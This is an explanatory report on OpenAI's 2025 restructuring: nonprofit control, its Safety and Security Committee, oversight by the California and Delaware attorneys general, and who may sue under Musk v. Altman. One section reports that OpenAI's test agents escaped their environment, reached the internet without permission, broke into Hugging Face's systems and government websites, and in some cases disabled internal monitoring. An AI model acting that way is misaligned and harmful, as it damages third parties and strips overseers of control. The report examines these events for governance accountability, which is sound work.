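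Both sides cited the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company published in 2018. OpenAI's lawyers cited its claim that OpenAI must be "on the cutting edge" to influence how AGI affects society. The campaigners cited its promise that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful, like-minded project that came close to AGI first, and would help it instead. OpenAI's need for capital is very important if it can serve humanity only by leading the field, but if it might do so better by holding back, it needs somebody in charge who is free to order that.

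Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to reject a later version of the plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The consumer group said OpenAI had operated as a for-profit company since at least November 2023.

### From the May reversal to the October agreements

On May 5, 2025, after talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that "control" might mean very little. The nonprofit would elect the company's directors, but the law would still require those directors to balance the mission against stockholders' returns. If the nonprofit fired directors who had favored profit, their replacements would have the same duty in the same circumstances and might reach the same decision. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit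 and not the company, so they would also lose any power that the nonprofit lost.

The campaigners asked for a clause in the company's founding certificate that put the mission ahead of every other interest. They also wanted the nonprofit to have enough power to enforce that clause, or a new, independent enforcer.

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on May 15 that the nonprofit would be able to remove the company's directors at any time and for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. They denied that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. Their denial was accurate for the May plan, but they were answering a petition from April 9, when the December plan was still OpenAI's official proposal.

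The talks soon covered safety as well as control and money. On September 5, after meeting OpenAI's lawyers, Bonta and Jennings warned the company's board about the safety of ChatGPT for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. In their letter, which MLex (2025) published, they called the recent deaths of young people who had used the chatbot "unacceptable" and said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this. Charity regulators usually concentrate on where the money goes, but Bonta and Jennings were treating the safety of a commercial product as part of a charity's legal purpose.

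Jennings also hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to examine the deal. Bonta's office signed its memorandum on October 27, and Jennings issued her statement the next day, when OpenAI announced that the restructuring was complete.

### Who owns the company and who chooses its directors

The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI says the warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, but it has not published how many shares are involved. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would serve the public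 better.

The Foundation controls the company's board through a special class of shares called Class N, since its 26% stake would not normally be enough. While it holds the Class N shares, only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up these shares.

The other stockholders can act against a director only by voting to remove them, which takes two-thirds of the votes held outside the Foundation. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which would be two directors on a board of eight. If each share carries one vote, Microsoft held more than a third of the outside votes, so the others could not have removed a director without its support. Not For Private Gain reads the clause as counting the Foundation's shares too, which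 would make removal harder.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the right has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seat with its own choice. Stockholders would have to organize a difficult vote just to exchange one of the Foundation's choices for another. Not For Private Gain is more concerned, since stockholders could single out directors they consider too devoted to the mission. The right could make a director more hesitant to anger Microsoft, even though it can't transfer control to investors.

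The public also gave things up in the deal. Under the old structure, profits above a cap went to the nonprofit. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts that cap at 100 times the original investment and reports that Mowshowitz thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the company. The memorandum records that Bonta relied on the deal being financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit, but outsiders can't check that judgment without the warrant's terms. OpenAI had also promised that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI once it existed. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now run through 2032 and include any AGI.

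### The mission-only rule and the Safety and Security Committee

The campaigners got part of the clause they had asked for. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The rule appears in the company's certificate of incorporation, which also protects directors and officers from liability for following it. On everything else, directors can balance the mission against other interests, as is usual for a PBC. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover other subjects on which profit and the mission could conflict, such as lobbying.

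Neither the certificate nor the memorandum defines exactly which issues count as safety and security issues. Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in many AI projects, so the rule could apply very widely. On a narrower reading, it might cover little beyond release decisions.

The rule also leaves directors more room than it first appears to. It bars them from releasing a model because the company wants the revenue. But the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, so a director could argue that a useful model will help millions of people, that OpenAI must stay ahead to have any influence, or even that the mission needs the revenue. Some of these arguments may be sincere and correct, but an outsider would struggle to tell them from disguised commercial reasons.

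The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) applies the rule to the development and release of models. It oversees safety practices throughout OpenAI, and the company must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over actions related to safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when a model meets the risk thresholds for release. The company writes its own safety policy, so without this power, a committee that disagreed with the policy could only check whether staff had followed it.

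The SSC's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The post went to Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and receives everything the company's directors receive. In October 2025, all the other Foundation directors, including the SSC's other members, sat on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI one year to have a second director who sat only on the Foundation's board.

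Directors on both boards must attend annual training on their separate duties, but the company's chief compliance officer helps teach it. Most of the company's directors must be independent of management and free of relationships that could compromise their judgment, and the company's board decides who meets that test.

Fried and Reiter think the 2025 structure leaves the Foundation's directors about as powerful as before, while Not For Private Gain calls it "a significant downgrade". Fried and Reiter focus on whether directors may still sacrifice investors' money, which they may on almost any subject. The campaigners focus on when directors must put the mission first. Before 2025 that duty covered everything the company did, and now it covers only safety and security.

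### Consent, notice and information

The memorandum gives the Foundation a veto over several corporate changes and gives Bonta's office advance notice of some of them.

| Decision | Who must approve it | What California's attorney general receives |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control of the company | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Change to the company's mission | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
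| Material reduction of the Class N rights | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Move of either headquarters out of California | The Foundation | 21 days' notice |
| Sale of material assets without a change of control | The Foundation | No specific notice |
| New governance guidelines for the company | The Foundation | No specific notice |
| Material change to the SSC's authority | The Foundation | Advance notice, with no set period |
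| Release of a model | The SSC, on safety and security | No specific notice |

The Foundation must also approve most new stock that would carry votes in board elections. In Delaware, Jennings's office gets advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

The 21 days start only when the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, so it can't use up the period with an incomplete notice. Bonta's office may hire experts to review the transaction and charge the Foundation for them, but only when the transaction requires 21 days' notice. The memorandum would not require the Foundation to pay for a specialist to examine whether a model was safe to release. It also gives the attorney general no power to forbid a proposed change, so the office would have to negotiate or sue to stop one.

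OpenAI must also make senior executives available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee available twice a year. It must help set the agenda and provide timely information. The memorandum does not require meetings with the SSC, even though the SSC makes the decisions that matter most for safety. The company must also publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. That is more than Delaware's PBC law requires, but OpenAI chooses what goes into the report.

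The company must give the Foundation the research, technology and staff it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that part-time directors could not supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts of their own. Under these terms, the Foundation would have little reason to blame the company if the SSC lacked such help.

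### When the SSC wants to delay a model

Suppose OpenAI has finished a new model and a rival is about to release a similar one. OpenAI's tests place the model below the company's risk thresholds, and the sales staff have customers waiting. The SSC suspects the tests missed a way to misuse the model and wants six more weeks of testing.

The SSC decides whether to delay the release. Managers can argue against the delay, but they can't release the model without the committee's approval. The committee's members aren't allowed to consider lost sales, but they may consider whether the rival's model is more dangerous and whether people would benefit from having OpenAI's model sooner. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays.

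Kolter would probably explain the delay to the company's board, but nobody would have to tell the attorneys general. Bonta's staff might learn about it at the next quarterly meeting if they asked the right question, and the public might read about it in the annual report if OpenAI chose to include it.

Stockholders could do very little to end the delay. The certificate protects the company's directors from liability for putting the mission first, and stockholders cannot remove Kolter, who has no seat on the company's board. The Foundation's full board could more realistically end the delay, because the SSC is one of its committees. The board could narrow the SSC's authority, but it would have to warn Bonta first. It could also try to replace the committee's members. The memorandum doesn't require notice of that, although Jennings might be entitled to notice of it as a significant change in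 governance. Foundation directors who did this to protect sales would violate their duty to the mission, and either attorney general could sue them. No clause in the agreements prevents Microsoft and the staff from applying the kind of pressure that reversed the board's decision in 2023.

The agreements do more to protect an SSC that wants to refuse a model than to expose one that gives in too easily. Suppose the SSC has the same doubts but approves the model after a short discussion because its members don't want a fight. Nobody inside the company has a reason to object. The attorneys general can in principle step in when the SSC lets a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, but they would first have to find out what the members knew and why they agreed. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to make the SSC record its reasons at the time of each important decision, but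 the memorandum doesn't require this.

### What would follow a breach

The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. It sets no fines and no timetable for correcting a breach. If OpenAI failed to publish its annual report, for example, Bonta could ask the court to order publication. That would be much easier than proving that directors had neglected a duty to humanity. Not For Private Gain therefore argues that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than they did before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business.

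The parties to the memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit, although many of its promises concern the company's conduct. A lawsuit would presumably be against the Foundation, which would then have to use its control of the company to correct the company's conduct. The memorandum gives members of the public no role in enforcement.

Bonta also conditioned his decision not to object on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI hid something important, he could challenge the restructuring itself. That threat was most useful before the deal closed. Once investors have bought and sold shares under the new structure, a court would be very reluctant to undo it and more likely to order OpenAI to comply with a particular term.

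Some of the terms that a court might have to interpret are secret. The memorandum defines the SSC's authority partly by referring to an unpublished resolution of the nonprofit's board from September 2024. The contract that gives the SSC its approval right is also confidential, though Bonta's office is entitled to a copy. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to release the resolution, to explain what it counts as a safety and security decision, and to confirm that the SSC's rights would survive a stock market listing. Unlike Bonta's staff, who can see at least some of these documents, journalists and campaigners can't compare OpenAI's conduct with them, so they are less able to alert an attorney general to a breach.

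### Dependence on two elected officials

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If he is right, the attorneys general are the main remaining check. Fried and Reiter doubt that they have "the will, the means or the political clout" to act effectively. Attorneys general have many other duties and few staff to supervise charities, and OpenAI can afford excellent lawyers.

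California also has an economic interest in OpenAI. The memorandum opens by praising the company for creating thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year of economic benefit for the state. It commits OpenAI to keeping both headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. An attorney general who has to win elections there would not want to be blamed for driving the company away, and so has a reason to avoid a fight with it. That doesn't mean Bonta traded safety for jobs.

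The agreements bind OpenAI no matter who holds the two offices, but they do not require a future attorney general to ask hard questions at the quarterly meetings or to sue. Having two states involved helps, since Jennings could act if Bonta did not. When the agreements were new, she said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Officials who are not parties to the agreements can also apply pressure, as the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) did when they wrote to Altman in August 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computer networks. Bonta has since opened an investigation into the same incident, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

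## The first year under the agreements

Bonta's investigation led to a lawsuit on November 16, 2026, a little over a year after he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. By then, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee had testified that the committee had delayed some models. OpenAI had also lost control of other models during testing, and the Foundation had appointed a second director with no seat on the company's board. The public knows about the Foundation's oversight mostly from that testimony, OpenAI's statements and critics who could not see the committee's records.

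### The delays Zico Kolter described

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Kolter. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, and that waiting for answers had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, reports that Kolter recalled no pushback when the committee used its authority.

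Kolter's sworn testimony suggests that the committee does more than approve whatever managers send it. Its requests for data may matter as much as the formal delays. Reading the evidence and asking for what is missing is the part of the committee's job that outsiders can most fairly demand.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the committee asked for the two delays, why, or how long they lasted. Kolter had chaired the committee for more than a year when the agreements took effect (Fortune, 2025), so one or both delays may predate them. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has never asked them for a major sacrifice. A delay could mean waiting three days for a missing test or three months while a rival takes the market.

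Kolter seems to read his committee's remit broadly. Days after the agreements, he said in an interview that it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" raised by widely used AI systems, not only existential dangers. The confidential contract that sets out the committee's rights may be narrower.

### Staff, directors and documents

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff worked on overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the people it announced were to work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive.

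The Foundation may have help that it has not announced. The company could be lending employees to the SSC under a confidential support agreement with the Foundation. But those employees would be checking the work of their own managers.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the Musk trial how he sees the division of work. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, which even Not For Private Gain does not expect the Foundation to do, so he was not admitting that the Foundation neglects oversight. But he did not mention oversight as part of the nonprofit's work, although the attorneys general had insisted that it keep that job.

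The Foundation's strongest sanction is its power to dismiss the company's directors. Overlap between the boards weakens that power, because most of the Foundation's own directors would be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the power to hire and fire becomes "effectively meaningless" if people on both boards turn out to be loyal mainly to the company. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

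Outsiders also lack an up-to-date standard for judging the SSC's decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. OpenAI promised to review it at least once a year, but by September 2026 it did not reflect the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down version", partly because it mostly covers models released to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models OpenAI uses internally. California can penalize OpenAI for breaking the newer framework. Nobody outside the company has comparable power over the older, stricter one, so it is largely up to the SSC to hold managers to it.

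### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The attack tested the Foundation's oversight because people at OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The June 27 and July 7 dates come from Not For Private Gain, which relied on details OpenAI had released.

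| Date in 2026 | What happened and what people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brought down an internal service, and staff opened a security incident |
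| July 7 | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| July 11 onward | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had attacked it |
| July 19–20 | An OpenAI security alert led staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

California Attorney General Bonta and OpenAI give different accounts of the discovery. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In its August account, OpenAI says it learned from its own alert and then notified Hugging Face. Either way, OpenAI made the connection more than a week after the break-in began, and after Hugging Face had gone public.

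The earlier failure reveals more about oversight. OpenAI concedes that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen activity on it in May. If the warning never reached the managers in charge of the response, it probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors.

OpenAI has a system that reads models' written reasoning and flags dangerous behavior, but it was not running on these tests. The company had reserved it mainly for work it considered riskier. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A director could have asked which tests ran unmonitored, and why, without any technical knowledge of the attack.

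### What the SSC did about it

On July 24 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Forlini 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). This is the clearest public statement about the committee's role. When OpenAI published its findings a month later, it named the security firm CrowdStrike and two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, but did not mention the committee or either board. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about the warning in May, the advice in June or the decision to resume testing in July.

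The agreements gave the SSC authority over the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked about all of these. But the committee can use its right to approve decisions only when somebody brings it the decision. A release is an obvious time to do that, whereas restarting a test after a server failure looks like routine engineering, and OpenAI runs a great many tests. Helen Toner, who lost her seat on OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis, told Forlini that outsiders need to see how AI companies use their own systems internally, "not just testing before they release products". The SSC needs to see this too. All the delays that Kolter described came before a release, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack had no release to delay.

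The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that the attack calls into question whether the company obeys the mission-only rule. The evidence for that is thin, because the rule limits what the company's directors may consider, and nothing public shows that they considered these tests at all. Staff could have missed the danger through poor communication, with no thought of profit. Bonta alleges a commercial motive, describing a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", but he has not yet proved it. The coalition acknowledges that Anthropic's and Meta's models also got into other organizations' systems during 2026, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Meta has no mission-controlled board, so this kind of failure can happen without one.

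The stronger criticism is that the Foundation had no visible way of learning about trouble early. Directors cannot supervise every experiment, but they can decide which events staff must report to them and check that the reports arrive.

### The pauses and the new rules

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading public model that summer, can use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive a top-priority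 alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rated the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical" for hacking ability, the first model to receive that rating. It said OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards. OpenAI released Astra two days later. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company was supposed to set out the safeguards for such a model before any model became that capable. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI improvised them instead. OpenAI maintained that they were sufficient under the framework. The SSC could still demand more than the framework requires, but it is harder to hold managers to a standard that they are still writing.

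In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. On September 28 it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

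A company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to do all this, and the mission-only rule protects directors who agree to such sacrifices. But the pauses are evidence about OpenAI's managers more than about the Foundation. In its August 18 and September 1 statements, OpenAI did not say who had ordered the delays or mention the SSC. Beaumont attributes the September postponement to concerns from OpenAI's researchers. The committee may have privately pressed for any of these decisions. Managers also had their own reasons, including angry attorneys general and a planned stock market listing.

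The new rules leave the Foundation's role unclear too. OpenAI says it now has clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its August account does not include a duty to tell the SSC. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This could help the SSC more, because it would have those documents to read while a model was still in training, when it could still catch a problem like July's.

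### The inquiries by California and the Federal Trade Commission

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco. He relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses whether or not a charity controls them. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and endangering the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants the court to order changes, impose civil penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he challenges, according to the complaint and Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

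California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. He says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, the agreements seem to be a poor source of information. They give his office the right to quarterly meetings with senior executives, but a year into the agreements he was complaining that he had been unable to learn what went wrong even by issuing subpoenas.

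OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports on the incident and to the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI published a good deal about the attack, more than the agreements specifically required, and its post said the attack "should never have occurred". Bonta's complaint is about what the company withheld, including the other incidents. He also cites OpenAI's disclosures against it, such as its October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. Using disclosures this way could make a company's lawyers wary of publishing similar findings.

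The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, began its own inquiry into whether leading AI companies put consumers at risk. On October 14 it served OpenAI and Anthropic with formal demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The commission has far more reach than a state charity office, but it is not responsible for enforcing a charity's mission.

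### Paul Christiano joins the Foundation's board

The agreements required OpenAI to have a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. He attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so OpenAI met this commitment about six weeks early. Not For Private Gain's September report, which found that OpenAI had not yet named the second director, is out of date on this point.

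Christiano is well qualified to question the company's safety claims. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem, and later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He fits the request in Not For Private Gain for a director with expertise in overseeing the company as well as in philanthropy.

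Christiano's arrival improves the SSC more than it changes the Foundation's full board. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who know the field well and owe no duty to the company's stockholders. On the full board, the nine directors who also sit on the company's board can easily outvote them. The committee still seems to lack full-time help, since Kolter runs a university department and Christiano is also a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

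The *OpenAI Report Card* treats the appointment as a last-minute public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing makes that plausible, and the uproar may well have contributed to the appointment. But Christiano's ability to do the job depends much more on what the company shows him than on its reasons for wanting him.

### How two outside groups graded OpenAI

Not For Private Gain went through 20 commitments one by one. Its grades, from before Christiano's appointment, came out as follows.

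| Grade | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N shares; the SSC can delay releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general; the SSC's contractual approval right |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
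| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | A second Foundation-only director; the annual report; committees of independent directors |

"Presumed compliant", the most common grade, mostly means that the group had seen no sign of a breach. For example, it presumed that the meetings with the attorneys general were taking place, although nothing about their frequency or content is public. It also presumed, without having seen the contract, that the SSC still had its contractual approval right. The group inferred the three "potentially noncompliant" grades from incidents, job announcements and directors' business ties.

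The *OpenAI Report Card*, from October 2026, is harsher and less careful. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". On safety, it faults the company for dropping the word "safely" from its mission and for closing safety teams. Not For Private Gain graded the mission commitment "compliant". The assessments of the mission differ because the two groups compared different dates. Not For Private Gain checked only whether the mission had changed since the restructuring, and it had not. Fortune (2026) reported that the shorter wording appeared in a tax filing for 2024, which the nonprofit released in November 2025. The *Report Card* is right that the mission lost a useful word, but this does not show a breach of the agreements.

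The *Report Card*'s evidence on the safety teams is weaker. It says in one passage that OpenAI dissolved four of them after the restructuring, but in another that this happened over roughly two years, which would mean that some were dissolved before the agreements existed. It also says that the Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks, was closed just before the Hugging Face incident. An AI-generated summary on an OECD incident tracker, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), puts the closure after the incident. If the team still existed in July, when the incident occurred, its closure cannot have caused the failure.

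Neither group is neutral. Both want the attorneys general to be tougher, which gives them a reason to read silence as neglect. Staff of two advocacy organizations, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed Not For Private Gain's report, and the campaign had called the restructuring "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The group behind the *Report Card* had written to Bonta in May 2026 that the board structure lacked sufficient safeguards, and its review says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put the mission ahead of profits. However, Not For Private Gain credited Kolter's testimony and often gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

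In its public replies, OpenAI has mainly discussed the Hugging Face incident and the lawsuit, and has said much less about the Foundation's supervision of the company. However, when it announced Christiano's appointment, the OpenAI Foundation argued that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and credited the two attorneys general with helping to strengthen the framework. The best answer to both groups would be a record of what the SSC asked for and what the company did about it.

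### The missing annual report

The company could have supplied some of that record in its annual report on the mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, counting from the restructuring. Not For Private Gain recorded in September that OpenAI had published none. The OpenAI Foundation listed none on its front page at the start of October, although the duty to report belongs to the company. By early December there was still no public sign of a report, so there are no disclosures to assess. OpenAI may be counting the year differently, or it may have released a report that drew no notice, though such a report would have done little to inform the public.

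If no report exists, the breach would be easy for Bonta to prove and for OpenAI to correct. Not For Private Gain expects the report to dwell on the Foundation's grants, which are easier to show off than its oversight. The Foundation said in March that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of the value of its OpenAI stake, now close to $200 billion.

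Not For Private Gain asked for details that would be harder to present as good news. It asked OpenAI to report how much money and how many staff it gives the SSC, so that outsiders can track the figures from year to year, and to explain how the committee learned of each safety incident and how it responded. It also asked whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, and how OpenAI would carry out its Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival.

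OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor or a hacker. For now, the most specific public fact about the SSC's work is that it formally asked for two delays, which the public knows because Kolter had to testify in Musk's lawsuit.

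## Musk v. Altman and who may sue

Kolter's testimony about delayed models became public because Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company. Musk lost *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026, after more than two years of litigation. The law lets very few people sue to enforce a charity's purpose, and the case reached trial only because a federal judge accepted that a donor may do so.

### Who can take the directors to court

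A charity's purpose can concern millions of people. If they could all sue, its directors might spend too much of their time defending decisions in court. California therefore limits who can sue for breach of charitable trust, which means using a charity's assets for something other than their intended purpose. Some limits come from section 5142 of the state's Corporations Code and others from court decisions.

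| Who may sue | Condition | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | None beyond holding the office | Bonta can sue, and Jennings has similar powers in Delaware |
| Serving director or officer | Must hold the post when the suit begins | Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board |
| Member, in the charity's name | The charity must have members | Musk says he was a member until February 2018 |
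| Holder of a property or contract right in the assets | For example, a gift that returns to the donor if the charity breaks its terms | Musk gave up any claim to have his gifts returned |
| Person with a special interest | Courts decide who qualifies | The trial judge held that Musk qualified as a donor |
| Relator, a private person suing with the attorney general's leave | The attorney general must agree | Musk applied and did not get permission |

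The second row excludes former directors, some of whom are among the best-informed people. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court ruled that directors who sue while in office can continue the suit after losing their seats, but former directors cannot start one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who say that Altman misled OpenAI's board, would have had to sue in the few days before they left it.

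Delaware has a different rule for public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic. Under section 367 of its PBC law, only stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so 2% would have cost about $17 billion. At Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would meet the $2 million threshold. A campaign group could afford that, but it would still have to overcome the law's generous protection for directors.

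The people a PBC is supposed to benefit cannot sue, because its directors owe them no duty based on that benefit. A duty to "humanity" would let almost anyone challenge almost any decision. Delaware avoids this by letting only stockholders bring the claim, but the mission is supposed to limit stockholders' profits.

### Whether a donor can enforce the mission

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, so his right to sue depended on his gifts. He gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. California law was unclear on whether a donor in his position could sue.

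In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court held that trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest" could sue to enforce a charitable trust, as could the attorney general. The court drew on the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, an influential summary of trust law that excluded donors from those who could sue, though the third edition, from 2012, includes them.

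OpenAI (2025) argued in an October motion that no California court had adopted this change, and that donors could sue only if they had kept a right to get their gifts back. It also pointed out that Musk had given through a sponsoring charity and through donor-advised funds. Donors to such a fund get an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it. OpenAI also said that Musk's gifts were for its general purposes, with no special terms for him to enforce.

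Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the first two arguments in January 2026. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she reasoned that California courts follow the current Restatement and that Musk had used his right to advise the funds. Excluding donors who give through intermediaries, she wrote, would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She left the third argument for trial because the two sides genuinely disputed whether Musk had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source.

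Her ruling supports donors who want to sue, but California's courts do not have to follow it, because a federal judge can only predict how they would read state law. OpenAI also cited earlier decisions that denied standing to donors who had kept no right to get their gifts back.

Gonzalez Rogers also held that section 5142 could apply to a nonprofit chartered in Delaware, because OpenAI keeps its charitable assets in California and mainly operates there. Ten days before Bonta's office signed the October 2025 memorandum, OpenAI had argued in court that the section covered only California corporations. Under that reading, Bonta could not have used section 5142 against OpenAI either, though he would have kept his powers under the state's charity supervision law.

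### From 26 claims to a verdict on two

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew the case in June, the day before a hearing. In August he sued again in federal court. He and his AI company, xAI, eventually made 26 claims, ranging from breach of contract to racketeering. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them before trial, including claims that the defendants had breached fiduciary duties owed to OpenAI itself. Those claims came closest to directly testing how the directors had treated the mission.

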